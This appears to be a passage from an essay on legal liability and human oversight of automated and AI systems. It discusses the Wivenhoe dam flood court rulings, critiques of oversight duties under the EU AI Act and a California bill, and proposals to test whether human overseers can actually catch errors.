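The engineers had run their flood model both with the rain that meteorologists forecast and with no further rain. They based their releases mainly on rain that had already fallen, because rainfall forecasts for a particular catchment are often wrong, and an early release would flood low bridges downstream and cut off communities, perhaps unnecessarily. But the dam's operating manual required them to choose their strategy from predictions made with the best available forecasts of rainfall and river flow.

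#### The trial judgment of 2019

Justice Beech-Jones of the Supreme Court of New South Wales found for the claimants. He read the manual as requiring the engineers to consider forecast rain when choosing a strategy, and found that they had not. In his view, reasonably competent flood engineers would have released more water earlier, leaving more space in the lake and reducing the flooding. He assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the state.

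#### The appeal of 2021

SunWater and the state settled their half for A$440 million, but Seqwater appealed and won. The New South Wales Court of Appeal judged the engineers by a Queensland statute under which professionals do not breach their duty if they acted in a way that a significant number of respected practitioners widely accepted as competent practice. The court held that the claimants had not proved a breach by this standard. In 2022, the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal.

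The trial judge relied mainly on what the manual required, while the Court of Appeal gave more weight to what competent dam engineers did in practice. Neither court held that engineers must follow a forecast or that they may ignore one.

The appeal ruling should reassure an engineer who overrides software for reasons colleagues would respect. It is less helpful with a new kind of AI, because professional practice is not yet settled. A standard based on what peers do can also protect a profession that is slow to adopt better forecasts. But if most dam engineers came to rely on a more accurate model, ignoring it could become negligent.

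Owners can reduce the uncertainty by writing clearer procedures. An instruction to use the best available forecast leaves open how much weight to give it. A rule that sets the release for each level of forecast rain would be easier to follow and to judge, though it could be badly wrong in a storm unlike those it was written for. An owner who allows departures from such a rule should say who may approve them. The case was not settled until more than ten years after the flood, and the courts had to reconstruct what the engineers knew from day to day, which is another reason to keep good records of forecasts and decisions.

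### Requiring a person who can oversee

Htin argues that laws such as the AI Act and California's bill require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee the machine. If a hospital buys AI because it detects patterns in scans that doctors cannot see, a doctor has no practical way to check its output, and the burden of checking "approaches infinity". Htin adds that a regulator who demands the impossible makes a breach of duty inevitable, and the blame will then fall on the operator. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

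This criticism fits the California bill fairly well, because the bill offered annual training but did not specify how much time, evidence or independence the approver should have. But it is incomplete as a description of the AI Act. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system, notice abnormal behaviour and stop it, and the Act separately requires deployers to ensure they have competence, training, authority and support. These duties fall on the provider and the deployer, so an engineer employed by the road authority does not break the Act by missing an error.

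Defenders of human oversight can also reply that a person who can't check every output is still useful. That person may have information that the machine lacks, and can switch the machine off if it starts to behave strangely. Removing the person because they miss many errors would lose these benefits.

These replies don't answer a narrower version of the criticism, which is that the Act requires that people be able to oversee a system but sets no test of whether they can. It sets no minimum review time and no rate at which overseers should catch errors, and providers of infrastructure systems mostly judge their own compliance. The technical standards meant to supply the details are late.

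Htin proposes making human capacity part of the duty of care. Organisations that use AI would have to design the work around what people can do and train them for the machine's failures. Developers would have to follow a recognised standard or face a presumption of negligence after an unexplained harm. Both would have to monitor systems in use and report failures. This would move some of the burden away from the operator. But a developer could complete a standard's paperwork and still ship software that nobody can check, so following the standard should not be a complete defence.

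Nuclear regulators test capacity directly by making operators demonstrate their skill in an operating test before they take the controls. An infrastructure regulator could similarly require a road authority to plant errors in the material its engineers review, with their usual deadlines and display, and report how many they caught. If the engineers caught few, the authority would have to give them more time or better evidence, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.
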